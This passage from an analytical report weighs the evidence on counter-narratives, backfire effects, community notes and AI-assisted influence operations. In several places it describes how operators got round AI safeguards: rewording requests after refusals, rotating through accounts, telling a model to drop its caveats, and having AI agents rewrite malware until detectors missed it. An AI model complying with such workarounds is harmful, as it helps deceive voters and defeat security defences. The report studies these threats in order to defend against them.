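None of these campaigns had a control group. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues, 2020) tested counter-narratives, which are messages designed to discredit extremist propaganda, in a controlled experiment on 886 American Muslims from an online panel. Participants read one short paragraph from the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector. The paragraph either described the suffering ISIS had caused (the social version), called such groups power-hungry liars (the political version) or quoted the Quran against killing (the religious version). A control group instead read a dull passage about political systems. Everyone then rated their support for ISIS on a seven-point scale.

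On average the messages lowered support slightly, and their content mattered more than who delivered them. The defector's political message lowered support the most, by 0.79 points, or about half a standard deviation. The imam's social message lowered it by 0.49 points. None of the other seven messages was clearly different from the control on its own.

The worrying results are for people with a high "need for closure", who want firm answers and dislike ambiguity. Earlier research links this trait to extremism, so Bélanger and colleagues treated them as most at risk. The table gives the p-value for a test of whether each message worked worse for them than for people low in the trait.

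| Argument | US government | Imam | ISIS defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Social | 0.10 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Political | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Five of the nine are below 0.05, and the paper describes all five as backfiring, which is a stronger claim than the tests support. They show that need for closure was more positively associated with support for ISIS among people who had read the message than among people who had read the control. A backfire in the strict sense requires that high-need readers of the message ended up more supportive than high-need readers of the control, and the paper doesn't report a test of that.

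All nine comparisons use the same control group of roughly 90 people, so these five results aren't separate pieces of evidence either. In that group, people with a high need for closure supported ISIS somewhat less. If that was due to chance, it would make every message look worse for them.

There are also doubts about the sample. Average support for ISIS was 3.03 out of 7, which is surprisingly high for ordinary Americans, half of whom had postgraduate degrees. Some participants may have answered carelessly, or may not have been who they claimed to be. The researchers also measured need for closure with just two statements, about enjoying a structured life and disliking unpredictable situations, and many people would agree with both.

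The result is still a good reason to test messages on their intended audience, since an average can hide harm to a minority. But it doesn't justify the advice in the paper's abstract that policy makers should drop counter-narratives altogether. The paper's conclusion is milder, allowing counter-narratives "only after careful consideration".

### What live campaigns bothered to measure

Reviews of the wider field mostly find a lack of evidence. Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020) reviewed the available studies in *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*. According to *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*, they found little evidence that counter-narratives make people less willing to take part in violence, though very few good studies had tested this. They found some evidence, though fairly mixed, that counter-narratives reduce hostility towards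 other groups.

*A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) covered only campaigns intended for real audiences. It found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns and rated 21 of the evaluations as low quality, 8 as moderate and one as high. Only three evaluations tried to measure attitudes to extremism directly. Two found no significant change, and the third found some improvement and some deterioration.

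Most of the others counted views, likes and comments. One reported almost 1.7 million views of its videos, but on average viewers watched only 8% of a video. It was aimed at Sunni Muslims, but most of the comments came from Shia Muslims, who already had strong reasons to hate ISIS. Another declared success although its questionnaires showed no significant change and none of its participants had found terrorist groups appealing to begin with. An AI system could produce numbers like these in any quantity, but they would not show whether it had kept anyone from joining a terrorist group.

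### How common backfire is

Much of the fear of backfire goes back to a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave people a correction explaining that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction, and conservatives who read it became *more* convinced that it had. The finding became famous, but the evidence for it was weak from the start. *Processing political misinformation* points out that when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the 2005 experiment in 2006, the correction made conservatives less convinced that Iraq had had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had come to matter less to conservatives by then.

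In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested for the effect on a much larger scale, with five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including the polarised ones where it should have been easiest to find. No correction backfired. According to Poynter (2016), an early version of the work, with 36 issues, had found one case of backfire, again on the Iraq weapons, but it disappeared when the correction was worded more simply. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, corrections had no detectable effect.

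Later work has also cast doubt on other reported backfires. In a 2017 experiment, listing vaccine myths beside the facts seemed to strengthen belief in the myths. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated the experiment with several questions per belief instead of one and couldn't reproduce the effect. A 2020 critique by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, summarised in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, attributes many such findings to the use of single questions. Answers to one question are noisy, so some groups will seem to move the wrong way by chance.

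Some interventions do backfire, though. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that teach people to spot manipulation. Some made viewers worse at recognising honest content or more willing to share certain manipulative posts, but the effects were typically small. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites an experiment in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policy after reading about the health effects of climate change.

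These findings fit together reasonably well if the kind of message matters. Wood and Porter corrected politicians' factual claims, which people can accept without changing sides. The drug advertisements told teenagers how to behave, and the climate message pushed readers towards a policy their party opposed. A benevolent agent therefore takes fairly little risk in telling Oak Street's voters that their school isn't flooded, and more in telling them what sort of citizens they should be.

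### Four ways to do harm, and what AI would change

A counter-message could do harm in at least four ways. Nobody has compared human and AI delivery on any of them, so the claims about AI below are inferred from results in other settings.

A response can publicise the thing it opposes. Katz accused the State Department of this, and the review by Treacy and colleagues describes a subtler version, in which counter-extremist videos on YouTube shared keywords with extremist ones, so a viewer could be two recommended clicks away from an extremist video. The danger seems smaller for plain corrections. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* showed some people only the fact-check of a claim they had never heard. In the first experiment, they relied on the false claim more a week later than people who had seen nothing, but the effect didn't hold up across the full series of experiments.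 Another team did find such a backfire, but *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests that this was because its corrections were odd, since an unprompted denial makes people wonder what prompted it.

AI would probably make counter-campaigns more likely to publicize the messages they oppose, because it removes the need to choose which ones to answer. A human team can answer only some of them, but a bot can reply to a thousand obscure accounts in a morning and draw some attention to each. Attaching a correction to the original post, or privately warning someone who has already seen it, largely avoids this problem.

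Opposing a behaviour can also make it look normal, as the drug advertisements may have done. A message can use the same mechanism to discourage the behaviour by showing that most people don't do it. ICSR's *Mass Media and Persuasion* (2022) concludes that mass media alone has no measurable effect on extremists' beliefs but can change behaviour by changing what people think their group approves of. AI's volume is a liability here too, because someone who sees a bot scolding hateful users under every second post will learn that every second post is hateful. A labelled bot is also poorly placed to show people what their group approves of, since it isn't a member of the group and its disapproval shows only what its operator thinks.

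Critics of government campaigns most often blame their failure on distrust of the messenger. Viewers of several campaigns in the review by Treacy and colleagues accused the sponsors of spreading propaganda against Islam, and hiding the sponsor made people more suspicious. Yet in the ISIS experiment, the government's messages did only slightly worse than the imam's on average. That survey named the government in a single sentence, though, which is a milder test than an official account that starts arguments. AI may not change much, since an AI label hardly affects persuasiveness and people's trust will depend mainly on who runs the agent. But covert AI accounts would be riskier, because one discovery could discredit thousands of apparently separate people at once.

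Finally, people may defend their views more firmly when a message seems to threaten their identity by attacking their religion, their party or their freedom to decide for themselves. AI looks most useful for avoiding this reaction. In the conspiracy experiments, where debunking worked, believers could change their minds without losing face in public, and the chatbot never got tired or sarcastic. Public replies lack that privacy and are much shorter, and on X, empathetic AI replies to hateful posts were followed by fewer deletions than no reply was. If this interpretation is right, the State Department's arguments would have worked better in private conversations, provided people were willing to have them.

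## Where attackers and defenders are unequal, and how much reach an offset needs

The counter-measures so far have been tried on different people and aimed at different outcomes, so no single score can rank them. The table compares the main ones on the conditions for an offset.

| Case | People targeted | Share reached | Timing | Effect | Persistence | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI warden (Wachowiak and colleagues) | People using a manipulative AI adviser | All | During the conversation | Manipulator got its way in 30% of cases, down from 65% | Measured at the time | 8.6 points fewer right decisions when the adviser was honest |
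| Correcting chatbot (Costello and colleagues) | People a chatbot had just misled | All | Within minutes | Belief down 19.2 points out of 100 | Measured at the time | None found |
| Covert assistant (Velez and colleagues) | US voters | 60% | Over eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | Not measured | Users slightly less willing to keep it |
| AI replies to hate (Bär and colleagues) | Authors of hateful posts on X | All got a reply | After the post | No clear improvement | Tracked for two weeks | Fewer deletions after empathetic replies |
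| German volunteers (Garland and colleagues) | People in political threads on Twitter | Unknown | After the tweet | Hate down from about 30% to 25% of tweets, with no control group | Some months, with a relapse | None shown |
| Nigerian videos (Jahani and colleagues) | Users who had engaged with ethnic hate | 46% | Before the next post | 2.5% fewer hateful posts | Perhaps four months | None shown |
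| Community Notes (Slaughter and colleagues) | Everyone who saw a post that got a note | Just over a third of views | After three quarters of the reposts | Reposts down 46% after the note, 12% overall | Life of the post | Very late notes may have revived old posts |
| Anti-drug advertising (Hornik and Jacobsohn) | Americans aged 9 to 18 | Over 94% a month | Mostly before first use | No benefit | None to measure | Possibly weaker opposition to marijuana |

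In the first two rows, researchers controlled the audience and the defending AI spoke immediately, undoing at least half of the harm. The real-world campaigns changed much less. The anti-drug advertisements reached nearly all of their intended audience, so wide reach doesn't help without a message that works.

### How far malicious AI operations have reached

How much reach an offset needs also depends on how many people the attackers reach, and most documented AI-assisted operations have reached hardly anyone. AI companies publish reports on the influence operations they find among their own users, and rate the operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stays in one community on one platform, while Category Four content has broken out into mainstream media. The scale tracks where a story spreads, but doesn't measure how many people saw it or whether they believed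 it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, and the operation did not get past Category Two. A Kenyan operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50 stayed in Category One. The widest genuine reach came through state media and other broadcasters. For example, a Russian operator placed AI-assisted propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic every day.

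OpenAI, the other big source of such reports, has found much the same. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably run from China, whose posts mostly got little or no engagement. A Russian campaign put in more effort, building a fake think tank with an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. According to *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), its typical posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

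OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that suggests reach depends heavily on the following of the account that posts. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts on X posted one each. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. Six tweets are only anecdotal evidence, but the case fits the finding that pieces of content differ far more in exposure than in persuasiveness.

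Some operations have found large audiences. Steel (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, counted at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that showed real influencers with AI voices and redrawn lips to stir up Canadians over the trade war with the United States. Their 3,201 videos got 22.1 million views in about three months, or roughly 6,900 each. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that used synthetic presenters and invented headlines to exploit interest in the war in Ukraine. Its operators seem to have wanted views more than political influence, but anyone with a political aim could copy the method.

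None of these totals measures how many people were reached, because one person can watch ten videos and operators can fake views, as the Russian bots described by Political Wire did. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* cites a New York Times count of at least 304 accounts on TikTok since January 2026, but the number of accounts is an even weaker measure of audience size.

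The companies' low figures also call for some caution. Anthropic stopped several of the operations before they could build an audience, and it can't see an operation once the content goes live. No AI company can see what people do with open models on their own computers. Still, it is probably true that most operations fail and a few reach hundreds of thousands of people or more, often within a day.

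### Cost and speed

False stories now take very little work to make. One person in Bangladesh used a script to request 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic found at least 300 of these stories, which the operator meant to use in livestreams for rural viewers. Checking a story takes longer because someone has to find evidence, and there may be none online about a local event. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterms that found professional organisations' fact-checks came a median of four days after the false narrative first appeared.

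This imbalance matters less than it seems. AI has also made checking easier. X's own bot, for example, submitted nearly 9,000 notes in June 2026. Defenders can also ignore most falsehoods, since articles that nobody reads don't need rebutting. But it is hard to know which few will spread. Answering everything wastes raters' time and may publicise obscure lies, while waiting to see what spreads gives the attacker a head start.

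That head start can matter a lot. The fake video about James Talarico, the Senate candidate in Texas, had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were still repeating its claim. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations says chatbots are especially likely to repeat false claims early on, when there is no authoritative rebuttal for them to find. Researchers call such a gap a data void. An attacker can create one at any time by inventing a claim, and can have supporting material ready to fill it.

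However, attackers do repeat themselves. Researchers connected the Talarico video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. Campaigns and platforms could therefore have warned voters to expect a fake accuser. AI companies could also make their chatbots point out when a claim has few or weak sources, as Brandt recommends. Both measures can be used before anyone has disproved the new claim, but they would help less against an attacker with a new tactic.

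### Freedom to lie and to hide

Schroeder and colleagues expected benevolent agents to be at a disadvantage because they can't ethically deceive people. But in experiments by Costello and colleagues, an instruction to be truthful weakened efforts to promote false claims far more than efforts to debunk them, so lying seems to help mostly those whose case is false.

Defenders lose more from having to admit what they don't know. In one of the Russian state-media operations, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A few hours after a rumour starts, an honest fact-checker can often say only that no evidence has turned up. Attackers can also make a story as exciting as they need to, while the truth behind a rumour is usually that nothing happened. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive"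 and simple enough for villagers to follow.

Attackers gain a clearer advantage from hiding. In the most elaborate case in Anthropic's report, an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. The agent then used a copy of the activist's account to hold political conversations with people the activist knew. As far as Anthropic could tell, these people didn't know the account was AI-assisted.

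Such text is hard to detect with software. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had AI models imitate more than 6,000 real users of Reddit and Telegram, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random AI-written post as more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Their best detector scored 0.97 on their own data but about 0.72 on posts by real AI-powered bots on Twitter. Existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on those bots.

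A platform can do better by judging all of an account's posts together, and Trokhymovych and colleagues report high accuracy with this approach. But earlier researchers had found the real bots in their test because the bots had all given themselves away at some point, so more careful operators may be harder to catch. A detector that scans millions of honest accounts will also wrongly flag many of them, even if its error rate is low.

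But an attacker who hides behind a new identity starts with no audience. The fake news sites and the fake think tank both had this problem. Some operators get around it by publishing on sites that already have readers. OpenAI found that articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who apparently doesn't exist, had appeared on real African news websites, although the same operation's Facebook pages had few followers. An election office can't pretend to be ten neighbours, but local people and newspapers already know its name and where to find it.

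### Choosing the target, and settling for doubt

An attacker can choose where to strike, so a defender has to watch everywhere. A Turkish company loaded Malaysian census data and millions of voter records into a platform it had built with Claude. The platform could target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies using divisions over race, religion and royalty. Anthropic found no sign that the operation's roughly 1,000 fake accounts had reached real communities, so a detailed plan doesn't guarantee an audience. But the defender doesn't know beforehand which of the 222 constituencies will get a rumour like the one about Oak Street.

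Targeting persuadable people could also make each conversation more effective. Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between the effects of promotion and debunking would be 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter of people and 17.5 for the least persuadable. An attacker who could identify the most persuadable people would therefore get about twice as much from each conversation as with the least persuadable. So would a defender, because people who trusted AI more tended to move further in whichever direction it argued. Political identification made no reliable difference. But the defender has to reach the vulnerable people in every constituency, while the attacker needs to reach them in only one.

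Attackers can also succeed without convincing anyone. The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, since people who learn that a forum is full of bots become suspicious of its real members. A correction can't easily undo that suspicion. If the election office proves that ten of the accounts reporting a flood were fake, it helps voters judge the rumour, but it also gives them a reason to doubt the next ten neighbours who report something.

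It's unclear how much this adds to the danger, because the experiments on AI persuasion mostly measured belief in particular claims. Some suspicion is useful because people are less likely to share a post they doubt, but they may also hold back true posts. Doubt is also enough for some attacks to work, since a voter who is unsure whether the school has flooded may stay home just like one who is sure it has.

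### What favours defenders

The owner of a platform is the only defender that can remove accounts, show a post to fewer people or attach a note to it, and it sees data such as login patterns that outsiders don't. In tests across seven platforms by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 fake likes, views and other engagement. The platforms removed just over half of the identified accounts on average, the highest rate so far in this series of tests. VKontakte and X removed more than most, while Instagram and TikTok, which hosted the fake Canadian influencers, removed only a small share.

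Some of this failure may be a choice. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money, so platforms have a reason not to search hard for them. Even if LeCun is right that the good side has more resources, those resources don't help if the companies that have them prefer to spend them on something else.

AI companies have a different sort of access, because their customers type their plans into the product. A Chinese user connected to law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports revealed a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A propaganda office that used only paid staff, and no AI, would have given away much less. The companies also help each other, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation.

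Safeguards in the leading models make attacks harder, but determined operators have found ways around them. The same Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. Later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after the company first exposed it and also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In Malaysia, when Claude refused to help with a fabricated dossier, the user negotiated over the wording and carried on building.

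One company's refusals can't stop an operator who can switch to another model, and a small open model is good enough for propaganda. Refusals still slow attackers down, and they may deter people who aren't very committed. They could matter more for the most capable models, particularly if only a few companies have such models.

People's reluctance to share things they think may be false is probably the defenders' best advantage. Costello and colleagues suggest that it could favor debunking where good and bad bots compete, even if both change beliefs equally well. That would be true where ordinary people decide what spreads, but less true of the operations that have reached large audiences, because those were spread by broadcasters, recommendation systems or accounts with a big following.

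### How many misled people a correction must reach

Suppose a malicious chatbot misleads 1,000 people and raises their belief in a false claim by an average of 13.6 points, as in the first of the conspiracy experiments. It has added 13,600 points of false belief in total. The correction in that experiment removed 19.2 points per person. To bring the total back to zero, it would have to reach a share *r* of the misled people such that

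*r* × 19.2 = 13.6, so *r* = 13.6 / 19.2 = 0.71.

So a correction that strong has to reach 71% of the people who were misled. With the second experiment's figures, 11.9 points added and 15.4 removed, it has to reach 77%.

Even this wouldn't undo the harm for everyone. At 71%, about 290 of the 1,000 people never hear the correction and still believe the claim 13.6 points more than they did at the start. The average returns to zero only because the other 710 end up more than 5 points more sceptical than they began. If the claim is that the Oak Street school has flooded, some of the 290 will stay at home instead of voting, and the added scepticism of the 710 won't replace those lost votes.

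The figure is also optimistic because the correction was immediate, well informed and shown to a captive audience. A real correction would come later and be less well informed, and many people would scroll past it.

The promotion also had a captive audience, and a passing lie on social media would surely move people by less than 13.6 points. If the lie and the correction both lost half their force outside the laboratory, the required reach would still be 71%. It would be higher if corrections lost a larger share of their force than lies did. They probably would, because writing a good correction, unlike lying, requires knowing what someone has already heard.

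A correction weaker than the original lie can't cancel it even if it reaches everyone. When researchers debunked theories about the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk within days, belief fell by only about 7 points. If a correction removed 7 points and the lie had added 13.6, reaching every misled person would cancel about half of the average shift. Reaching 46% of them, the share of its audience that the Nigerian advertising campaign reached, would cancel about 24%. These numbers come from different experiments on different people, so they only illustrate how quickly a weaker effect and limited reach shrink the offset.

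### How many reposts a note can prevent

Correcting people one by one isn't the only way to limit a falsehood. A note attached to a post can also stop it from spreading further. Its total effect is roughly

*reposts prevented = coverage × share of reposts still to come × reduction*

Coverage here means the share of misleading posts' reposts that go to posts that eventually get a note. Laprevotte gives rough figures for the other two inputs. Notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, so about 20% is still to come. Studies have found that notes cut reposts by 45% to 62%, and the table assumes a 50% cut.

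| Coverage | Reposts still to come | Reduction | Reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The 10% coverage in the first row is an assumption. Laprevotte cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one, so about 9% do. Many misleading posts never get a proposed note, which would make the true figure lower, but notes could cover more than 10% of reposts if they are more common on popular posts. The result would have to be several times too low for notes to prevent even a tenth of the spread.

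The formula does at least agree with measurements of posts that got a note. In data from Slaughter and colleagues, about a quarter of reposts came after the note, and the note cut those by 46.1%. Multiplying the two gives 11.5%, close to the measured reduction of 11.6% over the posts' whole lives.

The second row shows what AI note writers might achieve if they tripled coverage and got notes out much sooner. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the benefit would rise more than sevenfold. Cheaper writing helps with coverage, but speed is harder to improve because notes have to wait for human raters. The last row shows the most that notes could achieve. Even if every misleading post got a note the moment it appeared, half of the reposts would still happen. To prevent more, a platform would need a stronger measure, such as removing posts or recommending them less.

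Notes reduce views much less than they reduce reposts. Slaughter and colleagues measured a 13.5% fall in views. At that rate, notes with 30% coverage would prevent about 2% of all views if they appeared with half of the views still to come.

Notes can still change minds, because people who see a post with its note do get the correction. But the reach of notes is far below 71%. Just over a third of the views of posts with notes came after the note was added, so if 10% of misleading posts get notes, about 4% of all views of misleading posts would include one. In the more hopeful case, where 30% get notes and half the views come afterward, the figure is 15%. Even 71% would be enough only if a note of a sentence or two were as persuasive as a tailored conversation.

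### Why software is easier to defend

LeCun was discussing software security when he argued that attackers and defenders share the same technology, and the comparison works better there. If an AI finds a flaw in a program, the developer can repair it once and protect everyone who installs the repair, and an attacker can't undo that repair by being more persuasive.

This changes what happens as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment in finding software flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. A toy example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

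- If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has about 9 to use (100 × 0.1 × 0.9).
- If each finds 50%, the attacker has about 25.
- If each finds 90%, the attacker is back to 9.
- If each finds 99%, only about 1 is left.

Better AI on both sides would therefore make matters worse for a while and then better, if the number of flaws is limited and developers fix what they find. Defenders can shorten the bad period by getting the best tools first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software, without releasing the model generally. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI concluded that the model was a real advance at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much it helped in practice with finding them. Defenders need to find flaws before they can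 fix them, so the size of the head start is uncertain.

Defending software isn't always so easy, either. A repair does nothing for people who haven't installed it, and Anthropic lists criminals who race to attack them as soon as a flaw becomes public. Detecting malicious software is harder still. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could recognise its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote and retested the malware until it went undetected. The defenders had only learned to recognise one version of the attack, and hadn't removed the weakness it exploited.

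Most counter-messaging has the same problem as malware detection. Debunking the rumour about the flooded school doesn't stop another about a gas leak the next morning. And unlike the program in the toy example, a town has no fixed number of possible rumours. If the election office answers nine out of ten, 100 rumours leave 10 unanswered and 1,000 leave 100. So even if both sides invest more, the number of unanswered rumours may never fall.

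Some defences against false information do work more like software patches. If Google changed its AI tools to warn users whenever a new accusation had only weak sources, every user would get that protection at once, including people who had never heard of the fact-checkers. A platform that made it expensive to open a thousand accounts would hinder every swarm, whatever rumour it was spreading. Attackers would look for ways around these measures too, but the defender wouldn't have to find each misled person and change their mind.
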